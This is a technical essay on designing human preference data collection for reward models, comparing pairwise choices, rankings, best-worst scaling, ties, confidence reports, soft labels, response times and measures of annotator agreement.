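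The new direct assessment scores put the systems in nearly the same order as the old rankings. Across the seven language pairs in the presentation, the correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.92 (Romanian into English) to 0.997 (Czech into English). By 2017 direct assessment had replaced ranking.

This is a good argument for scoring when comparing whole systems, because averaging hundreds of scores for each system removes most of the noise. But the correlations don't show that a single score is reliable, and a reward model has to learn from individual answers. Judges of translations can also check whether a translation has the same meaning as a professional's, while judges of a letter to a landlord have no such reference. Ratings aren't always better even for translation. Zhao and colleagues cite later work by Song and colleagues, in which annotators agreed more when they saw translations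 side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

### Are the lower ranks worth having?

People often know little about the options they rejected, so they may guess more when ranking the lower options than the top ones. Economists have studied this since the 1980s because they use rankings in surveys about products, travel and the environment.

Economists test whether people apply the same standard throughout a ranking by treating it as a series of picks. They first estimate how much weight people give to each quality of the options using only the top picks, then repeat the estimate with the second picks added, and then the third. If the standard holds, the estimated weights should stay about the same and become more precise.

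In practice the weights often shrink with each added rank, as they would if the lower choices were more random. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed this pattern and developed a model in which the amount of noise can differ between ranks. Moshe Ben-Akiva, Takayuki Morikawa and Fumiaki Shiroishi went further in 1992 and allowed for people following different rules at different ranks. For example, a judge might choose the best letter for its legal accuracy and then order the rest by tone, which would bias the lower ranks.

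Noise alone can remove much of the benefit of a full ranking. If every pick is equally noisy, the three picks in a ranking of four provide as much information as 1.5, 1.33 and 1 pairwise comparisons, or about 3.8 in total. Suppose instead that the score gaps have 70% of their usual influence on the second pick and 50% on the third. Information scales with the square of this influence, so the total drops to 1.5 + 0.65 + 0.25 = 2.4. The judge then does two extra rounds of comparison after the top pick, and together they add only as much information as 0.9 pairwise comparisons.

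Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, argue that rankings may seem unreliable because of the model used to analyse them rather than the judges. The Plackett-Luce model, which economists call the rank-ordered logit, assumes that the random part of each judgement follows a particular distribution. Yan and Yoo calculated what happens when people rank perfectly coherently but the random part follows a different distribution, such as one in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely.

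| | True score | Estimate from top picks | Estimate from full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 1.85 |
| Option 2 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Option 3 (fixed at zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the second pick shrank the estimated weights by 17% and 31%, although nobody in the example had become tired or careless. The full rankings also predicted the top pick less accurately, putting the weakest option's chance of winning at 10.3% when it was really 7.3%. The estimate from top picks alone was exactly right. The example proves that shrinking weights are not enough to show that judges became tired or careless, but it doesn't show how often the formula causes the shrinkage in real surveys. In separate evidence of inconsistency, Foster and Mourato found in 2002 that nearly half of their respondents sometimes gave rankings that were not fully coherent.

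Under either explanation, lower ranks can distort the scores a developer uses to predict the winner. The developer can train one reward model on the top picks and another on the full rankings, then test which better predicts new top picks. Some economists have recommended using only the first few ranks. A developer who has already collected full rankings can follow this advice and add the lower ranks back if they improve the predictions.

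### Sorting eight videos at once

Rankings did very well in a hospital in Bern. Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues (*Setwise Comparison*, 2016) needed to train a computer vision system to measure how severely multiple sclerosis affects a patient's movements, and they first tried ratings. Four clinicians agreed on scores for 100 videos, then individually rescored a sample of the videos, taking about three seconds for each. Their individual scores matched the agreed scores only 23% to 69% of the time.

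The researchers then had eight neurologists judge 40 videos in two sessions at least three days apart. In one, they compared the videos in pairs. In the other, they sorted sets of eight on a touchscreen, from least to most disabled, and stacked videos that looked equal. Some videos appeared in more than one set, so an algorithm could combine the sets into a single ranking.

| | Pairs | Sets of eight |
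|---|---|---|
| Agreement between neurologists (1 is perfect) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Average correlation between two neurologists | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Average time for all 40 videos | 78 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Number of questions | 858 | 10 |

The neurologists reported no significant difference in workload. Sarkar and colleagues had expected sorting to be faster but somewhat less consistent, and were surprised that it improved both speed and consistency.

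Nearly all the time saved by sorting came from skipping comparisons. Ten sets of eight contain about 280 pairs, so sorting took roughly 5.1 seconds per pair, compared with 5.4 seconds when neurologists saw the pairs separately. A developer could also skip comparisons in a pairwise design by asking about only some of the pairs and using a formula to estimate the rest.

The gain in consistency is harder to dismiss, because the neurologists agreed more after fewer comparisons. Some of it may come from the choice of videos, since the researchers deliberately mixed mild and severe cases in each set, while the pairwise session included many close comparisons. Ties probably helped too, as 74 of the 80 sorted sets contained at least one. With eight participants, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

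Sorting also suited this material because the neurologists were experts looking for one quality in short videos, and they could move the videos around instead of remembering their order. In early trials they found five videos too easy, ten very tiring and seven about right. Eight long letters that differ in accuracy, completeness and tone would be much harder to sort, so the study is a better guide for images and short clips than for chatbot answers.

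### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling turns best-worst choices into scores. Its supporters argue that people find the extremes easier to identify than the second or third best. Each item appears in several different sets, and its final score is a simple count:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

The score runs from −1, for an item that is always the worst, to 1 for one that is always the best.

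Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with the nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases. They collected 20 annotations per term in each format, counting one best-worst choice among four terms as one annotation. To measure reliability, they randomly split the annotations in half, used each half to score the terms, and correlated the two resulting rankings.

| Terms | Best-worst | Ratings |
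|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling was more reliable than ratings overall, especially for the phrases that were hardest to judge. It needed 30% as many annotations as ratings did to reach a reliability of 0.95.

But that saving depends on counting a choice among four terms as equal to a rating of one. To reach 0.95, best-worst scaling needed three annotations per term, each showing four terms, so people read each term 12 times on average. Ratings needed ten annotations per term, so people read each term ten times. This hardly matters for single words, which take almost no time to read. For letters to a landlord, reading is most of the work, and the saving would largely disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that best-worst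 choices and ratings make different mental demands, but didn't try to measure the difference.

The method also relies on mixing items across many sets. In their experiment, each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten people judged each set. If one labeler judges four answers to one prompt, the only possible scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1. A developer can still train a reward model on such choices, but the reliability figures wouldn't apply. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extends the method from words to whole tweets, which are still much shorter than a page of text.

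In an economic study, *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst*, Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017) raise a different objection. They asked whether people reject the worst option for the same reasons that they choose the best. If so, a quality that makes an option more likely to be chosen as best should make it correspondingly less likely to be chosen as worst. In three sets of survey data, the two kinds of choice implied different weights for the options' qualities, even after the researchers allowed for different amounts of noise. They therefore doubt that best-worst data are suitable for predicting what people would choose first.

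A labeler might pick letter B as the best because it cites the right law, and letter D as the worst because it is rude. The labeler would then seem to care most about legal accuracy when choosing the best letter and about politeness when choosing the worst. A reward model that gives each letter a single score has to compromise between the two criteria.

This is compatible with Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that people's answers were repeatable, because Giergiczny and colleagues tested something else, whether "best" and "worst" choices measure the same thing. They are more likely to do so when people judge a single quality, such as how positive a word is. The economic evidence is also mixed. Hawkins and colleagues found in 2014 that best and worst choices fit a single underlying scale. In one of Giergiczny and colleagues' own surveys, people ranked options both by repeatedly choosing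 the best and by alternating between best and worst, and the two methods gave very similar rankings. Giergiczny and colleagues attribute the remaining differences in that survey to the statistical model, much as Yan and Yoo do for ordinary rankings.

A developer who collects both best and worst choices can store them separately to test whether the worst choices help. If a reward model trained on both predicts new picks better than one trained on the best choices alone, the worst choices are worth the extra effort to collect. Even if they don't improve predictions, a model that must avoid rude or dangerous answers can learn from what people reject.

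### Matching the format to the job

Sometimes none of these formats is suitable. Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers often had to choose among four summaries that were all flawed in some way, and that even honest labelers then struggled to be consistent. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is most serious may still agree that both faults are real.

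For the more common purposes, these are reasonable starting points:

| Purpose | Length of each option | Absolute standard needed? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model on answers to short questions | Long | No | Pairs, or picks from three |
| Train a reward model on summaries of a long text | Short | No | Picks from four to seven |
| Score many items on a single quality | A few words to a sentence | No | Best-worst choices from four, with each item in several sets |
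| Put images or clips in order, with few experts available | Quick to view | No | Sorting sets of about seven, with ties allowed |
| Learn what people most want and what they reject | Short or medium | No | Best-worst choices, with the two answers stored separately |
| Compare whole systems | Any | Yes | Ratings of single outputs, averaged over hundreds |
| Track quality over months | Any | Yes | Ratings, with the same old answers repeated in every batch |
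| Choose the best answer and check that it is acceptable | Any | Yes | A pair or a pick, then a yes-or-no question about the winner |
| Get a precise order and a meaningful scale | Short or medium | Yes | Pairs for most of the data, with careful ratings of a small sample |

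## Recording how sure the judge is

Suppose four judges all pick letter A, the short, firm letter to the landlord. The dataset then holds four identical records, although some judges may have been much surer of their choice than others.

| State | What the judge thinks | What would change the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | A is the only letter the tenant could send | A serious flaw in A |
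| Near-tie | A and B would work equally well, and A comes first | Any small improvement to B |
| Trade-off | A will get a quicker reply, but B would be stronger in court | Learning which of these the tenant needs |
| Not understood | B cites a law the judge can't check, so A feels safer | An explanation of the law |

Training raises A's score in all four cases. After a near-tie this does little harm, because another judge is about as likely to pick B. Judges who don't understand the letters can do more damage. If most labelers avoid legal citations they can't check, the reward model will learn that citing the law makes a letter worse. (Some people also answer without having any real preference, which matters more for measuring reliability.)

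Stiennon and colleagues give a real example of a trade-off between accuracy and conveying the point of a post. A woman wrote on Reddit about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary conveyed her worries better but invented a doubt about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but missed the point. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one, so the vote was close even though the summaries were very different.

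### Thurstone's account of a judgement

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone offered an explanation of why a person can prefer A to B today and B to A tomorrow. In his account, an option makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and these impressions form a bell curve around the option's true quality. A judge comparing two letters draws one impression from each letter's curve and picks the letter with the higher one.

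When two letters are close in quality, their curves overlap more, so the worse letter more often makes the better impression. If the impressions are independent, the chance of picking the better letter is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is a letter's true quality, *σ* is the spread of the judge's impressions of it, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose both spreads are 1. With a quality gap of 2, the judge picks the better letter with probability Φ(1.41), or 92%. With a gap of 0.5, this drops to Φ(0.35), or 64%.

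The chance of a correct pick depends only on the ratio of the gap to the spread. If the gap is 2 but both spreads are 4, perhaps because the judge barely understands the letters, the chance is again 64%. Even after repeating the comparison a hundred times, a developer couldn't tell from the picks alone whether the letters were nearly equal or the judge barely understood them.

The account extends to larger sets, in which the judge picks the option with the highest impression. If the impressions follow a slightly lopsided curve instead of a bell curve, the account gives exactly the Plackett-Luce formula. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to model how people pick the most positive word from a list.

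A single pick tells a developer even less about how sure the judge is than a hundred repeats of the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A developer who does the same has to ask judges how sure they are or infer it from something else.

### What confidence measures when there are several options

Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested what people mean when they say how sure they are. Participants saw 375 dots in each of three colours, plus one black dot. The researchers described the dots as three groups of people in coloured shirts, seen from above, and asked which group the black dot belonged to. Participants then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The dots stayed on the screen and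 there was no time limit, so participants didn't have to rely on memory.

Li and Ma compared three explanations of the ratings. In the standard theory, which they call the Max model, confidence depends on how probable the chosen option seems. In the Difference model, it depends on the gap between the two most probable options. In the Entropy model, it depends on the uncertainty across the whole set. Experiments with two options can't distinguish the Max and Difference models, because the probability of one option determines the probability of the other.

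For example, two judges might hold these beliefs about which letter is best:

| Belief in A, B, C and D | Highest belief | Gap between the top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 43%, 6%, 6% | 45% | 2 points | 1.53 bits |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 20 points | 1.92 bits |

The Max and Entropy models predict that the judge who is torn between A and B will feel surer, while the Difference model predicts the opposite.

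The Difference model fitted best in all three experiments, each with 11 to 13 participants. Li and Ma measured fit with the AIC, which penalizes models for extra parameters. The Difference model's AIC was better than the Max model's by 391, 541 and 100 points, and better than the Entropy model's by more than 1,100 points in each experiment. Participants received feedback in the experiment with the 100-point difference, but simulations suggested that easier dot positions could explain why the difference was smaller there.

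Li and Ma suggest that confidence reflects a person's sense of having made the best possible choice rather than the chance of being right. If this holds for text, a judge could be very confident in choosing the best of four bad letters.

In *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) also found that the gap between the top two options explained confidence best, for 17 of 25 people in one experiment and 11 of 15 in another. Participants judged which of three colours was most common in a cloud of dots. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy across sets of dots. When the counts changed from 98, 84 and 48 to 98, 72 and 60, people became much more accurate but no more confident. With 98, 72 and 72, they were more accurate than with the original set but less confident, probably because either of the other colours could look like a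 close rival. Between these two sets, a developer who gave more weight to confident picks would have favoured the less accurate ones.

A single confidence rating also gives little information about the options below the top two. Suppose the judge who is torn between A and B picks A and reports low confidence. Under the Plackett-Luce formula, the beliefs in the table give A a 51% chance of beating B and an 88% chance of beating D. If the developer splits the pick into three pairs and marks them all as doubtful, the two that don't involve B will carry too little weight. Asking the judge which other option came closest would fix this, because the developer could then mark only that pair as doubtful.

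### Ties and "I can't judge"

The simplest way to record doubt is a button for ties. A tie is evidence that two options have similar scores, and a reward model can learn from it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets still rarely allow this answer, because it seems to carry no useful information.

The Rao-Kupper model, which *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) sets out, adds ties to the Bradley-Terry formula. If *w* is an option's worth, then

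$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + \theta w_B}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,w_A w_B}{(w_A + \theta w_B)(\theta w_A + w_B)}$$

*θ* describes how readily judges call a tie. When *θ* is 1, they never do, and the first formula becomes Bradley-Terry. When *θ* is 2, they call a tie 33% of the time between letters with equal scores, 27% between letters with scores of 2 and 1, and 15% between letters with scores of 2 and 0. Ties are most likely when scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds the same probabilities into DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

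*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model will learn the wrong strength of preference if judges are forced to break ties. If they break ties at random, the Rao-Kupper formula gives the size of the error. For a true score gap of 1, a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn a gap of 0.90 when *θ* is 2, and only 0.58 when *θ* is 5. The distortion is therefore small unless ties are common. Some developers collect ties and then discard them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removes them because its training method requires a winner and a loser.

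A tie button doesn't suit every kind of doubt, however. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) distinguishes indifference, which is the information that two options are equally good, from incomparability, which is a lack of information about how they compare. If a judge presses "tie" because B's legal citation is impossible to check, training will pull the two scores together even if the citation is wrong and B is much worse. Separate buttons would avoid this:

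| State | Possible button | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | "A is clearly best" | Train on the pick |
| Near-tie | "A and B are about equal" | Train their scores towards each other |
| Trade-off | "It depends on what matters more" | Ask more judges, or set a priority in the instructions |
| Not understood | "I can't judge these" | Leave the answer out and ask someone who can |

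Existing screens come close to recording how sure the judge is. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), judges could answer A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option combines a verdict on the answers with the judge's inability to reach one.

The trade-off button is the hardest to justify. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that a button for incommensurable options assumes people can reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. The plainer wording in the table may help them do so, but that is a guess. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does treat conflict and indifference as separate in its model of a single person's choices. It points out that in a conflict the developer has to learn how that person wants to settle the trade-off, which no button can record.

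*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because they force people to choose between options that may not be comparable. This seems too strong for everyday prompts, since training on forced choices has produced models whose answers people prefer. The objection is more serious when the options express conflicting moral values.

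Pressing an "unsure" button takes almost no effort, so judges may be tempted to use it to skip hard questions. In the wetland survey, people shown four options seemed to use the status quo option this way. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite survey research to argue that offering an "unsure" answer doesn't encourage careless work. But their annotators were looking at handwritten digits, where skipping an item saves little time, while a labeler who skips four long letters saves several minutes.

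### Graded answers

A developer can ask for the strength of a preference instead of offering separate buttons. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. This takes one click, though the labeler has to decide what each point means.

People use such scales differently, as they do ratings from 1 to 10. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators compared AI-generated videos and marked each preference as "much better", "clearly better" or "slightly better". The annotators used the three labels in substantially different ways, and this didn't reflect disagreement about which video was better.

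Stiennon and colleagues handled this by setting a separate confidence threshold for each labeler. They compared each labeler's answers with their own and chose the threshold above which the two should agree 80% of the time on average. They used only answers above this threshold when choosing between finished reward models. For training, they found low-confidence answers less useful than high-confidence ones, but still better to include than to leave out. Thurstone's account predicts this for near-ties, since a pick that is right 64% of the time is still weak evidence.

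*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on how strongly a labeler prefers an option, as well as which option they prefer. It ranks the comparisons within a group, for instance all those from one labeler, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The reward model learns to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. The method uses only the order within each group, so it doesn't matter if one labeler says "clearly" more often than another.

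They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers with four human judgements per comparison. When they measured strength by the labeler's own choice of "slight" or "clear", accuracy on a separate test of reward models rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When they measured it by the level of agreement among the four judgements, accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Agreement was thus a better guide to strength than the labeler's own report, but it requires four judgements instead of one. A finer scale than "slight" and "clear" might also change the result.

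### Several acceptable answers and soft labels

In a set of four, a judge who is torn between A and B could tick both. This puts four pairs in order, because A and B each beat C and D, while an ordinary pick orders only three. If the developer asks every judge for two ticks, the reply works like a ranking with the order of the top two missing. With the scores used earlier, A comes first and B second 29% of the time, and the reverse happens 16% of the time, so the chance of ticking A and B is 45%, a total that training can use directly.

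Judges asked to select every acceptable option may tick the first one or two and barely consider the rest. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research that found this problem with "select all that apply" questions, so they asked for a separate "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every option. They did not ask for probabilities, because people are bad at putting numbers on their own uncertainty.

Replying about every option takes longer than replying about one. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that people need 4.4 seconds to label a single word as positive or negative, 6.5 seconds to pick one of four words and label it, and 17.3 seconds to rank all four and mark where the positive words end. If the options were long letters, the extra clicks would be a small part of the total time, unless they made the judge reread the letters.

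Pavlovic and colleagues turned the replies into soft labels, which divide the credit for one answer among several options. They counted a "yes" as 1 and, in one version, an "unsure" as 0.5. A judge who said "yes" to A, "unsure" to B and "no" to the others would give A two thirds of the credit and B one third. The developer averages these shares across judges and trains the model to match them:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{b=1}^{K} t_b \log P(\text{pick } b)$$

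Here *t* is each option's share. An ordinary pick gives one option a share of 1, so training keeps pushing that option's probability towards 100%. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 67% and B 33%.

480 people judged about 70 images each and said for every digit from 0 to 9 whether the image showed it. Earlier studies had credited soft labels with improvements that might have come from correcting wrong labels, so Pavlovic and colleagues also trained models on the majority vote from the same people. On images that people disagreed about in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their strongest model matched the original labels 69.8% of the time after training on majority votes and 73.7% after training on soft labels that gave "unsure" half weight. They thought it mattered more that calibration improved, with the model's probabilities coming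 closer to the spread of human answers. The gain may not carry over to judging letters, because doubt about whether a blurred 4 is a 9 is simpler than doubt about how to weigh clarity against legal detail.

For text, developers mostly build soft labels from several judges' picks instead of asking each judge how sure they are. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) measured how closely a model's uncertainty followed disagreement among people. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation rose from 0.13 with ordinary labels to 0.28 with soft ones, a clear improvement but still weak. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several judgements per comparison to train reward models that predict an average score and a spread for each answer, much as in Thurstone's account.

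Soft labels are especially useful for evenly split votes. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to one pair of summaries in OpenAI's data on which labelers split 11 to 11 and another on which they voted 22 to 0. Ordinary labels would require a winner for each pair, while soft labels would record 50% and 100%. They also trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The mixed set produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the worst. These results are a reason to keep doubtful comparisons, but not to collect only those.

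### Response time

A developer can also infer strength of preference from how long a judge takes, which requires no extra work from the judge. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, presented in 2024) uses a model in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it is strong enough to decide between two options. The larger the gap in value between the options, the sooner the person decides. The table shows what the paper's formulas predict, with time measured relative to a choice between equal options.

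| Gap in value | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. A developer could hardly distinguish a preference gap of 2 from a gap of 4 from picks alone, because people nearly always choose the better option in both cases. But the decision takes half as long with the larger gap. When preferences are weak, response time barely changes with the size of the gap, and the picks are more informative.

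Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on three sets of real choices about snacks and risky food options. Given the same total time, a program that used both response times and choices was better at finding a person's favourite than one that used choices alone. They warn that response times may be less reliable for crowdworkers, whose attention varies. They also assume that a person always needs the same time to take in the options before starting to decide.

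That assumption is reasonable for snacks but not for letters. At 240 words a minute, reading the tenant's question and four letters takes about three minutes, and a letter that is 60 words longer adds 15 seconds, so a few seconds of hesitation between A and B would be hard to detect. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a training method that is less sensitive to errors in estimated decision times, and it worked well in partly simulated tests with images. They too note that reading time in language tasks may depend on the text.

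Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on the real chatbot comparisons in MultiPref, comparing each labeler's times only with that labeler's other times and grouping texts by length. They found that response times were not a useful measure of preference strength. This may be because the labelers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. Response times might work better with a simpler form, but for long answers, paying for a second judge currently looks like a safer way to tell how close a decision was.

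## Measuring whether the answers are reliable

A second judge can show how close one decision was, and second judgments over many questions show how far a developer can trust the data. The usual measure is the agreement rate, or how often two judges give the same answer to the same question. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their best-of-four questions to five labelers each. Two of the researchers later answered 100 of these questions in each of two tasks, one to pick the happiest continuation of a story excerpt and the other to pick the best summary of a Reddit post.

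| Who answered | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |
| Two people picking at random | 25% | 25% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. This looks like a slip, because the full table in the appendix gives those figures for pairs of labelers.)

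Even the researchers, who had designed the tasks, agreed on only about 60% of the questions. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to questions that often required choosing among four flawed summaries. The summaries also tended to be similar, because one language model had written all four. Low agreement among honest labelers makes careless ones hard to spot, since a labeler who disagrees with a colleague half the time may be doing nothing wrong.

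### Why raw agreement rates mislead

OpenAI's later agreement rates look much better. When Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries instead of four, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the subset that researchers had judged most often, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labelers who trained InstructGPT. They presumably calculated this rate over pairs of answers, since the labelers ranked four to nine answers at once.

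But two people who click at random agree 50% of the time on a pair and only 25% of the time on a set of four. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. If *P* is the agreement rate, it is

$$\frac{P - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

| Judges | Format | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, two labelers, continuations | Best of four | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019, two labelers, summaries | Best of four | 46% | 0.28 |
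| 2019, two researchers, summaries | Best of four | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2020, two labelers, summaries | Pair | 72% | 0.44 |
| 2020, two researchers, summaries | Pair | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2022, two labelers, chatbot answers | Ranking of four to nine | 72.6% | 0.45 |

The fairest comparison uses the researchers' scores, because they understood the task and took it seriously in both years. They scored 0.48 with four options and 0.46 with two, each give or take about 0.07, so there is no sign here that four short summaries were too many for a careful judge.

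Labelers improved from 0.28 to 0.44, but the format wasn't the only thing that had changed. In 2019 OpenAI wanted answers back very quickly, and the labeling company, Scale AI, altered its usual quality checks to deliver them. In 2020 labelers had more time and closer training. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons where either judge was indifferent, which removes some of the closest calls and raises agreement. The three studies therefore can't isolate the effect of the number of options.

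The difficulty of the question matters a great deal too. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries by the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, which set a model's summary against a person's. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. In chance-corrected terms that is a range from 0.30 to 0.90, with the same people and the same format. (The 95% shows that the researchers could settle their differences, but it isn't agreement between independent judges.)

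Even the corrected figures aren't directly comparable between formats. Suppose two judges both follow the Plackett-Luce model with the scores used earlier for the four letters to the landlord. They will pick the same letter from the full set 40% of the time and agree on a randomly chosen pair 63% of the time. The corrected scores are 0.20 for four letters and 0.26 for pairs, although the judges are identical. Equal corrected scores would therefore suggest that the people who saw four options judged slightly more consistently.

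Correcting for chance agreement can also understate reliability. The formula above assumes that guesses fall evenly on all the options, which is reasonable when the developer shuffles them. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, estimates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each answer. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 comparisons and had a kappa of 0.000. This happens if one annotator gives the same answer 200 times and the other does so 199 times, because chance agreement is then also 99.5%. Both may have been right almost every time, but there were too few exceptions to test whether they could recognize one.

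### When labelers agree with each other and not with the researchers

A simple model shows what agreement rates should look like if the only problem is noise. Suppose each question has one answer that all careful judges share. Each judge gives this answer with probability *c* and otherwise picks at random. Two judges then agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = c_1 c_2 + \frac{1 - c_1 c_2}{K}$$

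In this model, the product *c*₁*c*₂ equals the chance-corrected agreement, so for two equally careful judges, *c* is the square root of that agreement. On summaries, *c* is 0.69 for researchers and 0.53 for labelers. We can predict how often a researcher and a labeler agree by multiplying these two values and putting the product back into the formula.

| Task | Researchers' *c* | Labelers' *c* | Predicted agreement | Observed |
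|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 0.70 | 0.42 | 47% | 44% |
| Summaries | 0.69 | 0.53 | 52% | 38% |

The prediction for continuations is well within the margin of error. For summaries it is 14 points too high, about two and a half times the combined uncertainty. Under this model, agreement between two groups always falls between the rates within each group. But labelers agreed with each other on 46% of the summary questions and with researchers on only 38%. This suggests that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't. For the model to produce 38%, the labelers' shared answer would have to differ from the researchers' on about 40% of questions.

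With 100 questions, some of the gap could still be due to chance, but it could also come from the labelers' suspected habit of rewarding copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. If many labelers used this shortcut, they would have agreed more with each other and less with the researchers, and a developer who looked only at the 46% agreement among labelers would have mistaken the bias for reliability.

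The quality control may have made things worse. Scale AI first had a few trusted labelers answer many questions, and used the questions on which several of them agreed as benchmarks. It then mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted labelers rewarded copying, this procedure would have removed freelancers who didn't.

Later evidence suggests that liking copied text wasn't always a mistake. In 2020, better-trained labelers still rated the first three sentences of a news article above the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgements and found 20 in which the ratings differed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The labelers' written explanations made sense. However, this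 evidence comes from news articles, and the unexplained gap in 2019 was on Reddit posts.

A developer needs judgements from outside a group of labelers to find a bias they share. Stiennon and colleagues had researchers answer some of the labelers' questions throughout the project. Across the training data, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, so the gap seen in 2019 had closed. This shows only that labelers had adopted the researchers' standard, which could itself be biased.

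### Checks on a single judge

When two judges disagree, one may have been careless, or they may want different things. Asking the same judge the same question again helps to tell which. Five checks take little enough effort to mix in with ordinary questions.

| Check | What the developer does | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Asks the same question again much later | Random answers | Any steady bias |
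| New order | Repeats the question with the options shuffled | Choosing by position | A liking for length or confident wording |
| Dropped loser | Repeats the question without one of the rejected options | Context effects | Errors that don't depend on the other options |
| Cycle | Asks about A and B, B and C, and A and C separately | Standards that shift between pairs | A wrong standard that the judge applies steadily |
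| Known answer | Includes a question with one clearly right answer | Inattention | Subtle mistakes and shared bias |

People are often less consistent than expected when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had asked, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, though with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same", which would have counted as a mismatch.

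These rates limit how often different judges can agree. If two judges answer independently, they can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. If labelers repeat their own picks 68% of the time, they can't reach 80% agreement with each other unless the questions change.

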